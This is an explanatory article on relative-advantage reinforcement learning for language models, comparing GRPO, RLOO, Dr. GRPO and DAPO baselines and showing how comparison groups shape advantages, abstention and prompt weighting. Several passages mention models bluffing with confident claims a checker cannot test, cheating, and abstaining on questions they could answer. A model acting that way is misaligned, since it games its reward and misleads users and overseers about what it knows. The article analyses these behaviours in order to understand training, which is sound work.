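# How the choice of comparison group in relative-advantage reinforcement learning shapes which behaviors get reinforced

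## What is a relative advantage, and what is each answer compared with?

Many language models go through reinforcement learning late in training, after they have learned from a large body of text and usually from examples of good answers. The model writes its own answers, a checker gives each one a score, called the reward, and the training program adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics and programming, the checker is often a program that compares the final answer with a known solution or runs tests. For other tasks, it is a second model that has learned to predict which answers people prefer.

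A reward alone does not show whether training should make an answer more or less likely. Verma (2026) points out in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* that a reward of 0.7 might be a very good result on a hard question or a poor one on an easy question. Most methods therefore subtract a reference value, the baseline, from the reward and train on the difference, the advantage. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative advantage become less likely.

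In relative-advantage methods, the baseline is the average reward of other answers, and designers must choose which answers to include. They usually choose the model's other attempts at the same question. Some methods instead use every answer in the current batch, the answers to one type of task, or only the answers that took the same approach to the question. The same answer with the same reward can have a positive or negative advantage depending on this choice. This matters for behaviors that designers often do not score directly, such as admitting ignorance, stating doubt, declining a request, bluffing, and cheating.

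When such a behavior becomes more or less common during training, the comparison is only one possible cause. The reward itself may favor the behavior, or the behavior may spread from other prompts, because every prompt trains the same weights. These causes need different fixes, so it helps to distinguish them from the start.

### One turn of the loop

The training program draws a batch of prompts and has the current model answer each one several times. Each complete answer is a rollout. While the model writes, the program records the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) the model picks. The checker then gives each rollout a reward.

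The program then computes a baseline from the rewards of a set of rollouts, called the comparison group, and subtracts it from the reward of the rollout it is evaluating. The result is the advantage, which is the same for every token in that rollout. If a rollout reasons carefully for a page and then gets the last line wrong, the careful reasoning receives the same penalty as the mistake.

In the last step, the program changes the weights to raise the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lower the probability of the rest. This change is usually capped. Verma explains that once a token's probability has moved by about 20% from its recorded value, the update stops pushing it further. Many setups also include a KL anchor, a penalty for moving away from the starting model's output probabilities, though Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many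 training runs for reasoning now switch it off. The updated model then writes the next batch of rollouts, and the steps repeat.

### Three formulas and a group of eight

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) traces baselines to the REINFORCE algorithm, which Williams published in 1992. REINFORCE could use a running average of all past rewards as its baseline. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the method behind most early training on human feedback, instead trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward that a prompt will bring, and uses that prediction as the baseline. The critic is usually about as large as the model being trained, and any drift in its predictions also shifts the advantages.

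Two papers from February 2024 dropped the critic and instead compared each answer with the model's other answers to the same prompt. Ahmadian and colleagues applied REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which Kool and colleagues had proposed in 2019, to language models. RLOO compares each answer's reward with the mean reward of the others. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao and colleagues, 2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which subtracts the mean reward of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 answers per question to train a model with 7 billion parameters. Their rewards came from a learned reward model rather than a simple checker. Part of their case for GRPO was that it compares rewards within a question, which suits reward models because they typically learn from comparisons between answers to the same question. GRPO has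 since become the common choice where a program can check the answer.

A third rule, centering, only subtracts the mean. Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant, uses this rule, dropping both the division by the spread and a correction for answer length.

If a group of eight rollouts for one prompt has two right answers (reward 1) and six wrong ones (reward 0), the group's mean reward μ is 0.25 and its standard deviation σ is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. In the formulas, r is the rollout's own reward.

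| Rule | Advantage | Each right answer | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centering only (Dr. GRPO) | r − μ | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| RLOO | r − mean of the other seven rewards | +0.86 | −0.29 |
| GRPO | (r − μ) / σ | +1.73 | −0.58 |

RLOO compares each answer with the average reward of the other seven. The baseline is 1/7 for a right answer, because one of the others is right, and 2/7 for a wrong answer, because two of the others are. Leaving out an answer's own reward makes its baseline independent of that answer, which, as Lambert explains, keeps the estimate of the update unbiased.

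The first two rows differ only by a factor that depends on the group size. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that a centered advantage always equals the RLOO advantage times (G − 1)/G, where G is the size of the group. Here G is 8, so the factor is 7/8, and 0.86 times 7/8 is 0.75. If the group size is fixed, a slightly larger learning rate for the centered advantage removes the difference. No single learning rate can do the same for GRPO, because σ changes from prompt to prompt, so dividing by it changes how much easy and hard questions count.

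In all three rows, right answers get positive advantages, wrong answers get negative ones, and the eight advantages add up to zero. With one prompt and only two possible rewards, the choice of formula changes only the size of the advantages. When there is a third kind of answer, an advantage's sign can depend on the other answers in the group.

### One abstention, two signs

Abstention is declining to answer for lack of knowledge, such as by saying "I don't know". Hedging is answering while stating uncertainty, in words or as a probability. Refusal is declining a request because the model judges it harmful or not permitted, not because it lacks knowledge. Honesty is a match between what the model says and what it has grounds to believe. A model that abstains on a question it would get right nine times in ten is therefore not being honest about what it knows. A bluff is a confident claim that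 earns reward because the checker cannot test it.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to abstain when they lack the knowledge to answer. A right answer earns +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. If two of eight rollouts abstain and the other six are wrong, the group mean is −0.75, so after centering each abstention gets +0.75 and each wrong answer −0.25. If two rollouts abstain on another prompt and the other six are right, the mean is +0.75 and each abstention gets −0.75.

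The abstentions are worded alike and earn the same reward. In the first group training makes them more likely, in the second less.

This change of sign is mostly not a defect. If R rollouts in a group of G are right and W are wrong, the centered advantage of an abstention is (W − R)/G, which is positive exactly when wrong answers outnumber right ones. A model that answers correctly with probability q earns an average reward of 2q − 1 by answering and 0 by abstaining, so abstaining is better only when q is below one half. Comparing the rollouts for a prompt gives an estimate of whether q is above or below one half. A designer who wants "I don't know" on questions beyond the model's knowledge, and answers on the rest, wants the sign to change in this way.

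Wei and colleagues tracked the two situations separately while training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In groups with only wrong answers and abstentions, the share of abstentions rose over training. In groups with abstentions and at least one right answer, it fell, which they describe as the intended behavior. They call the two kinds of group pro-abstention and anti-abstention, but abstentions can have a positive advantage even in an anti-abstention group. With one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, for example, the mean is −0.5 and each abstention gets +0.5.

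In a contrasting run from the same paper, the reward was +1 for a right answer and −1 for everything else, so an abstention scored the same as a wrong answer. The group average can't be lower than −1, so an abstention's advantage can't be positive. At best it is zero, when every other rollout is also wrong or abstains. Abstention quickly fell to almost nothing in that run. The comparison with the group suppressed it because the reward scored it no higher than a wrong answer.

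### Which other answers?

According to *Shrinking the Variance* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the most common comparison group is the set of answers sampled for the same prompt. Because all these answers respond to the same question, its difficulty cancels out. But sampling takes a lot of compute, and even large training runs often use 16 or fewer answers per prompt, which makes the average noisy. ReMax, a method from 2023, compares each answer with just one other, subtracting the reward of the answer the model gives when it always picks its most probable next token.

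Other methods average over the whole batch. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, subtract the mean over all prompts in the batch, which typically holds 1,024 samples or more, so the average is stable and one rollout per prompt is enough. They object that same-prompt comparison rewards an answer for beating other answers to the same prompt rather than for being good. But a batch average contains no information about the particular question. If the batch mean is +0.5, every abstention gets −0.5, including the two on the prompt where all six attempts at an answer failed. The failed attempts get −1.5, so abstaining still scores higher than guessing there. Whether such a shift changes what the model learns or only adds noise needs a separate argument. Zeng and colleagues blend the two averages, giving more weight to the batch mean when the prompt means are noisy and to the prompt mean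 when prompts differ a lot from one another.

Answers can also be grouped by task type, which is broader than a single prompt but narrower than the whole batch. This matters when one training run mixes tasks whose rewards have different scales, such as summaries and multiple-choice questions. *GoLongRL* (2026), a method for training on long documents, scales advantages by a spread computed for each task type rather than for each prompt. EMA-GRPO, which *Distributional Reward Calibration and Budget-Neutral Credit Assignment for Multimodal RLVR* (2026) describes in its survey of earlier work, keeps a running estimate of the spread for each task.

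A comparison group can also be narrower than the prompt, containing only rollouts that share a behavior. *Stratified GRPO* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains agents that can query a search engine, and compares each rollout only with others that made the same number of searches for the same prompt. It calls the ordinary comparison "apples-to-oranges". *ARC* (Tong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) fixes the behavior in advance. During training, an instruction in the prompt prescribes one of four strategies (answer directly, ask for clarification first, confirm the user's intent, or report progress along the way), and all rollouts in the group follow it. After training, the instruction is removed and the model chooses a strategy itself. Tong, Tan and colleagues worry that reward models favor some styles, so a clarifying question in a mixed group may score lower than a direct answer for reasons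 unrelated to quality.

For agents that act in many steps, the group can consist of single steps taken in the same context, as in *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A step whose context occurs only once in the batch has nothing to be compared with, so it contributes nothing to training. Every narrow group carries a similar risk. If abstentions are compared only with other abstentions under the rewards above, each one earns 0 and the group mean is 0, so the advantage is 0 on every prompt, whether or not the model knew the answer.

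### Subtract, divide, discard

A method can subtract the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, divide by the spread of the group's rewards, or discard the group. Bay and Yearick treat dividing and discarding as operations on the same number, the standard deviation σ. With right-or-wrong rewards and k right answers out of G, σ equals √(k(G − k))/G. It is largest when the group splits evenly and zero when all the rewards are the same. GRPO divides by σ, but Dr. GRPO does not. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, discards groups where σ is zero and samples more prompts to replace them, but still divides by σ in the groups it keeps.

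Subtracting the mean and dividing by the spread are separate operations, and methods combine them in different ways. One version of REINFORCE++ subtracts the prompt's mean but divides by the spread of the whole batch, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) reports the same combination in Lite PPO. The survey also covers Reinforce-Rej, which discards groups whose answers all received the same reward, then trains on the raw reward of +1 or −1 without subtracting or dividing. A method can therefore have two comparison groups, one for the mean and one for the spread, and a claim about the effect of one may not hold for the other.

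A group in which every rollout earns the same reward is called a silent group. GRPO's formula would then divide zero by zero, so implementations either add a small constant to the denominator or set the advantage to zero, which is the rule stated in *Where to Spend Rollouts* (2026). Either way, every advantage is zero, and no answer to that prompt is reinforced or discouraged in that round. Under the three-valued reward, this happens when all eight answers are right, all eight are confident errors, or all eight are abstentions. A model that always gets a question wrong and never abstains therefore gets no correction from that question, as long as its answers are compared only with each other.

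## When does the comparison group change what is learned, and when only the noise?

For a wide class of baselines, the average update is the same, up to a constant factor, whichever baseline the designer picks. The choice affects only how much individual updates vary around that average, even when it changes the sign of an answer's advantage or makes it zero. For example, "I don't know" might get −0.75 against one set of answers and zero against another, but with these baselines the model learns the same thing about abstaining, on average, from either comparison. There are exceptions, and several are standard practice.

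### Why the baseline drops out on average

Let π(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y to a prompt. The gradient ∇ log π(y) is the direction in which the weights must move to make that answer more likely. For each sampled answer, training moves the weights in proportion to (r − b) ∇ log π(y), where r is the reward and b the baseline. If b does not depend on which answer the model happened to give, the baseline's average contribution over all possible answers is

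b · Σ π(y) ∇ log π(y) = b · Σ ∇π(y) = b · ∇ Σ π(y) = b · ∇1 = 0.

The first step uses the rule for differentiating a logarithm. The last step holds because the probabilities add up to one whatever the weights are, so giving every answer the same bonus cannot make them all more likely.

The baseline can still depend on many other things. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, note that it may be random, and may depend on the prompt and on the model's other answers to it. This covers RLOO. The ordinary group mean seems to break the condition, because it includes the answer's own reward. But if b is the mean of the other G − 1 rewards, the group mean is μ = (r + (G − 1)b)/G, and therefore

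r − μ = (G − 1)/G · (r − b).

Centering therefore differs from RLOO only by the constant factor that Bay and Yearick describe, so the guarantee also holds for centering, up to that factor. The same algebra applies to the mean of a whole batch of N rollouts, where the factor is (N − 1)/N.

### Two prompts, three baselines

Suppose a batch contains two groups of eight rollouts, one for an easy prompt and one for a hard prompt, again with rewards of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong one. On the easy prompt, six rollouts are right and two abstain. On the hard prompt, six are wrong and two abstain. Measured against the prompt mean, abstentions have an advantage of −0.75 on the easy prompt and +0.75 on the hard one, as before. Measured against the batch mean, which is 0, they have an advantage of 0 on both.

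We can measure what the model learns by tracking the log-odds of abstaining, log(a/(1 − a)), where a is the probability of abstaining. Suppose a is 0.25 on both prompts. An abstention with advantage A then raises the log-odds by 0.75A, and any other answer with advantage A lowers them by 0.25A, because making other answers more likely leaves less probability for abstaining.

On the easy prompt, the pushes add up as follows. The last row uses the ReMax baseline, which is the reward of the model's greedy (most-probable-token) answer, and assumes that this answer is right.

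| Baseline | Value | Each abstention | Each right answer | Total push on abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt mean | +0.75 | −0.75 | +0.25 | 2(−0.75)(0.75) − 6(0.25)(0.25) = −1.5 |
| Batch mean | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 − 6(1)(0.25) = −1.5 |
| Greedy answer | +1 | −1 | 0 | 2(−1)(0.75) − 0 = −1.5 |

With the batch mean as the baseline, the abstentions have zero advantage, but the model still learns to abstain less on this prompt because training makes the six right answers more likely, which leaves less probability for abstaining. On the hard prompt, every sign flips and the total is +1.5 for all three baselines, assuming the greedy answer there is wrong. The proof also covers the greedy baseline, because the greedy answer's reward does not depend on the sampled answer. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, describes how ReMax generates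 and scores the greedy answer separately.

The totals match here because two abstentions in eight is exactly 25%, but they differ in other samples. If k of the eight rollouts on the easy prompt abstain and the rest are right, the total push is −k(8 − k)/8 with the prompt mean and −(8 − k)/4 with a baseline of 0. With no abstentions, the prompt mean gives no push and the zero baseline gives −2. With four abstentions, the prompt mean gives −2 and the zero baseline gives −1. Averaged over many samples, the zero baseline gives −1.5 and the prompt mean gives about −1.31, which is 7/8 of −1.5, consistent with the formula for the group mean.

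*BASIS* (2026) objects to the batch average used in REINFORCE++ because it may be far from the reward the model can expect on a particular prompt. Such a gap adds noise to the updates. In the example, each right answer on the easy prompt gets +1 instead of +0.25, so the update also reinforces accidental features of those six answers, such as their wording or length, four times as strongly. These effects cancel over many samples, but they are present in any single update.

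### A centered advantage is a set of pairwise comparisons

The group mean is an average over the answers in the group, so subtracting it is the same as comparing an answer with each member in turn and averaging the differences:

rᵢ − μ = (1/G) · Σⱼ (rᵢ − rⱼ).

The update for the whole group can be written as a sum over pairs of answers. Each pair contributes the difference between its two rewards times the difference between its two gradients, divided by the group size G. Training therefore moves probability from the lower-scoring answer in each pair to the higher-scoring one, in proportion to the gap between their rewards.

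The easy prompt gives 2 × 6 = 12 pairs of an abstention and a right answer. Each pair lowers the log-odds of abstaining by 1/8, so the total is again −1.5. Pairs of two right answers contribute nothing. In a group of G samples with R right answers, W wrong ones and K abstentions, the total push on abstention is K(W − R)/G, because pairing an abstention with a wrong answer adds 1/G and pairing it with a right answer subtracts 1/G. Pairs of a right and a wrong answer have the largest reward gap, but they only shift probability from wrong answers to right ones.

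When answers to the same prompt are compared, a behavior becomes more likely through comparisons with answers that earn less and less likely through comparisons with answers that earn more. If the behavior never appears in the group, the group does not directly change its odds. A bluff that the checker accepts earns as much as a correct answer, so comparing the two does not discourage bluffing.

Several papers use this pairwise view. *Trinity-RFT* (2025), which describes a framework for reinforcement fine-tuning, derives exactly the standard update with the group mean as the baseline from a loss defined on pairs of answers. *AMIR-GRPO* (2026) uses the rewards in each GRPO group to form pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and adds a second training objective based on these pairs. That objective follows Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on such pairs without a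 separate reward model.

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, use the pairwise form to work out how noisy the update is. They prove that GRPO's gradient is a U-statistic, a type of estimate that averages some function of two samples over all possible pairs. Their main analysis leaves out GRPO's division by the spread. Standard U-statistic theory splits the gradient's error into two parts. The larger part would remain even if the baseline were the model's exact expected reward on each prompt, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/G. The other part comes from estimating the expected reward with a group average, and it shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/G².

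Zhou and colleagues measured gradient errors on 500 arithmetic questions, using versions of a half-billion-parameter model. The group mean was already close to the ideal baseline with eight answers per question, and the two were almost indistinguishable with 32 or 64 answers. Using no baseline gave the largest error at every group size.

### How large should the group be?

Large groups have a cost. If the program can afford only a fixed number of rollouts per step, more answers per prompt means fewer prompts. For B prompts with G answers each, Zhou and colleagues bound the gap between the trained model and the best achievable one by an expression that grows with

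c₁/B + c₂/(BG) + c₃/(BG²),

where c₁ measures how much the gradient varies between prompts, c₂ the noise that remains with the ideal baseline, and c₃ the cost of estimating that baseline. With the product BG fixed, the bound is smallest at G = √(c₃/c₁). The best group size therefore depends on the model and the data, but not on the number of rollouts available.

Their training runs support this only loosely. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model did best with groups of 32 at four of five checkpoints, but most differences between group sizes were not statistically significant over five runs. On the harder MATH problems, with a 7-billion-parameter model and a single run per setting, groups of 64 were best at two budgets and groups of 128 at the largest. At the smallest budget, accuracy ranged only from 74.9% to 78.2% and did not rise or fall steadily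 with group size.

Zhou and colleagues also prove that, as groups grow, the group mean becomes as good at reducing gradient noise as any baseline that depends only on the prompt. They assume that the squared size of an answer's gradient is uncorrelated with its reward. Han and Hu doubt that this holds for language models, because longer answers have larger gradients and length tends to correlate with reward.

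The assumption also fails in the two-prompt example, where an abstention affects the log-odds of abstaining three times as strongly as a right answer does. On the easy prompt, the baseline that minimizes noise in the update to these log-odds is 0.25, well below the mean reward of 0.75. With that baseline, each abstention contributes −0.25 × 0.75 and each right answer contributes −0.75 × 0.25. Both equal −0.1875, so eight rollouts always total −1.5, however many are abstentions.

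Group size has less effect on how often a rare behavior appears in training. If a model abstains once in a hundred attempts, the expected number of abstentions in 6,400 rollouts is 64, whether the rollouts are split into 800 groups of eight or 100 groups of 64. About 62 of the small groups (8%) and 47 of the large ones (47%) would contain at least one abstention.

### Baselines that depend on the answer

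The proof fails if the baseline depends on what the model did. *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Action-Dependent Baselines* (Thomas and Brunskill, 2017) points out that a baseline b(y) that differs between answers cannot move outside the sum, so the sum need not be zero. Each training step then improves r − b(y) instead of r.

Grouping answers by behavior creates a baseline of this kind. If training compares abstentions only with abstentions and attempts only with attempts, the baselines on the easy prompt are 0 for abstentions and +1 for attempts. All eight advantages are then zero, so the push on abstention is 0 instead of −1.5, and drawing more samples would not correct this.

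The usual correction for a baseline that depends on the action, given in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues, 2018), adds back the gradient of the baseline's expected value. Several earlier papers had used corrected baselines to train simulated robots, and credited the faster learning they reported to less noise. Tucker and colleagues examined the published code and found a different cause. The code for one method, Q-Prop, divided the main term, but not the correction term, by the spread of the batch, so the two no longer balanced and the estimate was biased. On two simulated robots, this biased version beat TRPO, an older method without such a baseline, but Q-Prop did no better than TRPO once Tucker and colleagues divided both terms.

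They found a related problem in the code for another method, which fitted its baseline to the current batch and then subtracted it from the rewards in that same batch. A flexible enough baseline could match every reward, so the differences would all be zero and the model would have nothing to learn from.

These experiments did not involve language models, but they show that an implementation detail that looks like a noise-reduction method can change what training optimizes, and that this change can improve results.

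### Division by the spread, and answers from another model

Dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation breaks the guarantee in a different way. Within a group, it multiplies every advantage by the same positive number, so no sign changes. But the standard deviation depends on the rewards in the group, including the answer's own. Division therefore reweights easy and hard prompts, and with three reward values it also changes the relative weight of different groups for the same prompt. The standard deviation is 0.33 for a group with one abstention and seven right answers, and 0.93 for a group with one abstention, four right answers and three wrong ones. Division therefore increases the first group's weight relative to the second's by a factor of 2.8.

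The proof also assumes that the model being trained wrote the answers. In large systems this is only approximately true, because separate software usually generates the answers with slightly different token probabilities, and the weights may have changed before the answers are used for training. Programs correct for this by multiplying each term by the ratio of the new probability to the old one, usually capped to prevent extreme values. Han and Hu show that with a capped ratio, adding the same constant to every reward changes the average update, which cannot happen without the cap. If the program uses one ratio for the whole answer, subtracting the group mean solves the problem. If it uses one ratio per token, as GRPO does, subtracting the mean generally leaves some bias unless the program also centers the gradients.

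When the sampled answers come from a distribution very different from the model's own and training does not correct for this, the baseline can determine what the model learns. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes an attempt to train away rare bad outputs by deliberately sampling more of them. At first the baseline was the average reward of those mostly bad samples. Some bad outputs scored above that average, so training reinforced them, and the model quickly learned to produce answers that were bad but not the worst. A higher baseline helped. One option is the expected reward of the model's ordinary answers, which keeps training from reinforcing a bad output merely because the other samples are worse.

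*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) analyzes the related case of a model learning from another model's answers. In that case, a baseline stabilizes training by reducing or removing the influence of answers with negative rewards, which also limits how much the model can learn from them.

### Same average, different outcome

Two baselines with the same average update can still lead to different learned behaviors, because a training run takes a finite number of steps and each step changes which answers the model samples next. An unlucky early update can therefore make later updates in the same direction more likely.

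Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Beyond variance reduction* on a toy problem with three options worth 1, 0.7 and 0. The learner started with about a 0.6% chance of choosing the best option. They compared two baselines, one above the least noisy value and one below it by the same amount, so the average update and its variance were the same for both. With the higher baseline, all 15 runs ended on the best option. With the lower one, the learner settled quickly, in some runs on the option worth 0.7.

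A low baseline gives almost every action a positive advantage, so the learner reinforces whatever it tries. A high baseline makes the learner less likely to repeat what it just tried, which slows learning but keeps it trying other options. In a simple problem with rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1, between 5% and 22% of runs got stuck on the worse option, with more runs getting stuck at larger step sizes.

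*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) extends this with a proof. Without a baseline, the learner has a positive chance of never finding the best option, but with its current expected reward as the baseline and a suitable step size, it finds that option with probability one. The baseline helps by making the updates less aggressive, not by reducing their variance, which is unbounded in both cases.

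Both papers prove their main results for natural policy gradient, which takes very large steps when it samples an unlikely option. Language models train with more cautious updates, so the failure rates do not carry over. But Chung and colleagues saw similar patterns with the ordinary gradient, and the two-prompt example reproduces the mechanism. Suppose the easy prompt is in a batch of mostly hard prompts, with a batch mean of −0.75. Each abstention on the easy prompt then gets +0.75. The average push on abstention is still about −1.5, but a group in which four or more of the eight rollouts abstain makes abstaining more likely on a question the model can answer. This happens in about one group in nine. With the prompt mean, it cannot happen when every attempt is right, because every comparison between an abstention and an attempt favors the attempt.

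The closest test on a language model is an ablation in *From Absolute to Relative* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2026), which used a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. They replaced GRPO's group mean with a fixed baseline of 0.5, halfway between the rewards for a wrong and a right answer. They also tried a fixed baseline of 1 in their own method, which adds a ranking of the answers to the reward. In both cases, performance dropped significantly, the share of answers cut off at the length limit became unstable, and accuracy declined late in training.

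A likely explanation is groups in which every answer gets the same reward. When all eight answers are right, the group mean leaves every advantage at zero, but a baseline of 0.5 gives each answer +0.5 and reinforces whatever wording the model happened to use. Niu and colleagues report that the share of groups with mixed results fell below 40% late in ordinary GRPO training, so with a fixed baseline most groups would by then have been adding this kind of noise. The ablation does not separate noise from bias, though. GRPO normally also divides by the spread of the group's rewards and caps its probability ratios, and with either of these in place, a fixed baseline and a group mean no longer give the same average update.

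## How does comparing within one prompt weight easy and hard questions?

When a method compares answers only within a prompt, a question's influence on training depends on how often the model already gets it right. Questions with evenly mixed results have the most influence, and questions the model always gets right or always gets wrong have none. Dividing by the spread of the scores changes how steeply the influence falls between these two cases. Some researchers object that this division gives very easy and very hard questions too much weight, while others object that it gives them too little.

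### The size of an update

Suppose k of the G rollouts for a prompt are right, with reward 1, and the rest are wrong, with reward 0. Let s₊ be the average of ∇ log π(y) over the right answers and s₋ the average over the wrong ones. Moving the model's parameters along s₊ − s₋ shifts probability from wrong answers to right ones.

Centering gives each right answer an advantage of (G − k)/G and each wrong answer −k/G. The average update over the group is therefore

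(1/G) · [k · (G − k)/G · s₊ − (G − k) · k/G · s₋] = k(G − k)/G² · (s₊ − s₋).

Dr. GRPO's update multiplies the contrast s₊ − s₋ by σ², where σ = √(k(G − k))/G is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. GRPO divides every advantage by σ, so its update is σ(s₊ − s₋). Bay and Yearick call this result the group-standard-deviation identity. It is exact for any group size, as long as the rewards are right-or-wrong and the model has not changed since it wrote the answers. It leaves out the cap on probability ratios, the KL anchor and GRPO's length correction.

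For groups of eight, the factors are:

| Right answers out of 8 | Dr. GRPO (σ²) | GRPO (σ) | GRPO relative to Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 1 or 7 | 0.109 | 0.331 | 3.0 times |
| 2 or 6 | 0.188 | 0.433 | 2.3 times |
| 3 or 5 | 0.234 | 0.484 | 2.1 times |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 2.0 times |

Under both methods, the factor is largest when a group is evenly split between right and wrong answers, but GRPO's factor falls more slowly as the split becomes more uneven. When a group has only one right answer, the factor is 44% of its even-split value under Dr. GRPO and 66% under GRPO.

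DAPO uses GRPO's weighting factors but replaces groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. If the replacements come from new prompts in the same pool, each prompt keeps its relative influence, and the batch contains more groups that provide a training signal. If they come from sampling new answers to the same prompt until some are right and some are wrong, easy and hard prompts gain influence because they need the most resampling.

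### What each method climbs

Let p be the model's success rate on a prompt. In a large group, σ² is close to p(1 − p). The gradient of p itself is p · s₊, and because the gradients average to zero over all answers, p · s₊ + (1 − p) · s₋ = 0. Together these give

∇p = p(1 − p) · (s₊ − s₋).

Dr. GRPO's update is therefore ∇p, so it performs gradient ascent on the success rate p. GRPO's update is ∇p / √(p(1 − p)), which is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) briefly derives this arcsine objective. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) treats it as one case of a general pattern, in which the choice of advantage determines which increasing function of the success rate training maximizes.

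Statisticians have long used the arcsine function to even out the noise in estimated success rates. When the true success rate is p, an estimate from G attempts has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/G), which is larger near one half than near 0 or 1. After the transformation 2 arcsin √p, the standard error is about 1/√G for almost any p. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) makes this connection and notes that both objectives are highest at a success rate of 1, although training may take a different path to it.

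The path matters when a model cannot solve everything, because a change to the weights that helps on one prompt can then hurt on another. Suppose a change raises one question's success rate from 5% to 10% and lowers another's from 50% to 45%. The average success rate stays the same, so Dr. GRPO's objective does too. On the arcsine scale, the first question gains 0.19 and the second loses 0.10, so GRPO's objective increases. It would also increase if the first question's rate rose from 90% to 95% instead, with the same drop in the second.

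Dividing by σ can also change the balance between the reward and the KL penalty. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* explains that dividing by σ also scales a KL penalty inside the reward, but not a separate penalty added afterwards. With a separate penalty, the division strengthens the reward relative to the penalty, especially on very easy and very hard prompts.

### Too much weight, or too little?

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) started the debate with *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, which introduced Dr. GRPO. They argued that dividing by the spread of a question's rewards gives more weight in the update to questions that are too easy or too hard, because their rewards vary little. They called this the question-level difficulty bias. Two months later, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) reported the opposite bias in *DisCO*, that GRPO gives such questions too little weight.

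The two papers measure weight differently. Liu and colleagues compare GRPO with the gradient of the success rate p. GRPO multiplies each prompt's contribution to that gradient by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is smallest when p is 50%. Li and colleagues look at the factor in front of the contrast, which for GRPO is √(p(1 − p)) and is largest when p is 50%. The table shows both measures at success rates of 50% and 5%. Its last row is a variant Li and colleagues tested that gives the contrast the same weight on every prompt.

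| Method | Weight on the contrast | At 50% and 5% | Weight on a gain in success rate | At 50% and 5% | Climbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | p(1 − p) | 0.25 and 0.05 | 1 | 1 and 1 | p |
| GRPO | √(p(1 − p)) | 0.50 and 0.22 | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 2.0 and 4.6 | 2 arcsin √p |
| Equal contrast | 1 | 1 and 1 | 1/(p(1 − p)) | 4 and 21 | log(p/(1 − p)) |

GRPO gives very easy and very hard prompts more weight than Dr. GRPO does, but its update is still largest when half the answers are correct. Under GRPO, the contrast on a prompt with a 50% success rate has 2.3 times the weight of the contrast on a prompt with a 5% success rate. Under Dr. GRPO, the ratio is 5.3. Li and colleagues write that Dr. GRPO reduces this imbalance, but by their own formulas it increases it.

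In GRPO, the average squared advantage is 1 in every group with mixed results. The average absolute advantage is twice the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is largest at an even split. In a lopsided group, only the rarer kind of answer gets a larger advantage than it would in an even split. The handbook *What Broke & Why* (2026) mistakenly states that very easy and very hard prompts get larger advantages than prompts with an even split.

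The two papers also recommend opposite changes. Liu and colleagues propose dropping the division, which moves weight toward questions of medium difficulty, while Li and colleagues want to move it toward very hard and very easy ones. They argue that training should not neglect what a model can learn from one right answer in ten attempts, and that a model still has mistakes to correct on a question it gets right 90% of the time.

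Li and colleagues tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. When they weighted the contrast between right and wrong answers equally across questions, the share of questions with all answers right rose faster and the share with all answers wrong fell faster. Their full method, DisCO, scored on average 7% higher than GRPO on six mathematics benchmarks, but it also replaces the cap on probability ratios and the KL penalty, so the gain can't be attributed to the weighting alone.

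The experiment by Liu and colleagues provides less evidence about difficulty because it removed the division and the length correction together, so it does not show the effect of removing the division alone. They trained a model of the same size on competition mathematics. With GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after the reward's growth had slowed. With Dr. GRPO, which makes both changes, answer length stayed under control and wrong answers became much shorter. The length correction explains this difference well, because it divides a wrong answer's penalty by its number of tokens and so penalizes each token less in a longer answer.

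### Silent groups in a real set of problems

With right-or-wrong rewards, all G answers are right with probability p^G and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G, so the silent-group rate is

p^G + (1 − p)^G.

With eight rollouts, the chance that all are right or all are wrong is below 1% for a question the model gets right half the time and 66% for one it gets right 5% of the time.

Bay and Yearick applied this formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems that records how often Llama-3.1-8B solved each one in 64 attempts. On average, 59% of groups would be silent with four rollouts, 44% with eight, 32% with 16 and 17% with 64. Drawing groups of eight directly from the recorded attempts gave 43%, close to the formula's result. Llama failed all 64 attempts on 4.0% of the problems and succeeded in all 64 on 7.2%. Groups from these problems count as silent at any size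 here, although some of the problems would presumably give mixed results with enough more attempts.

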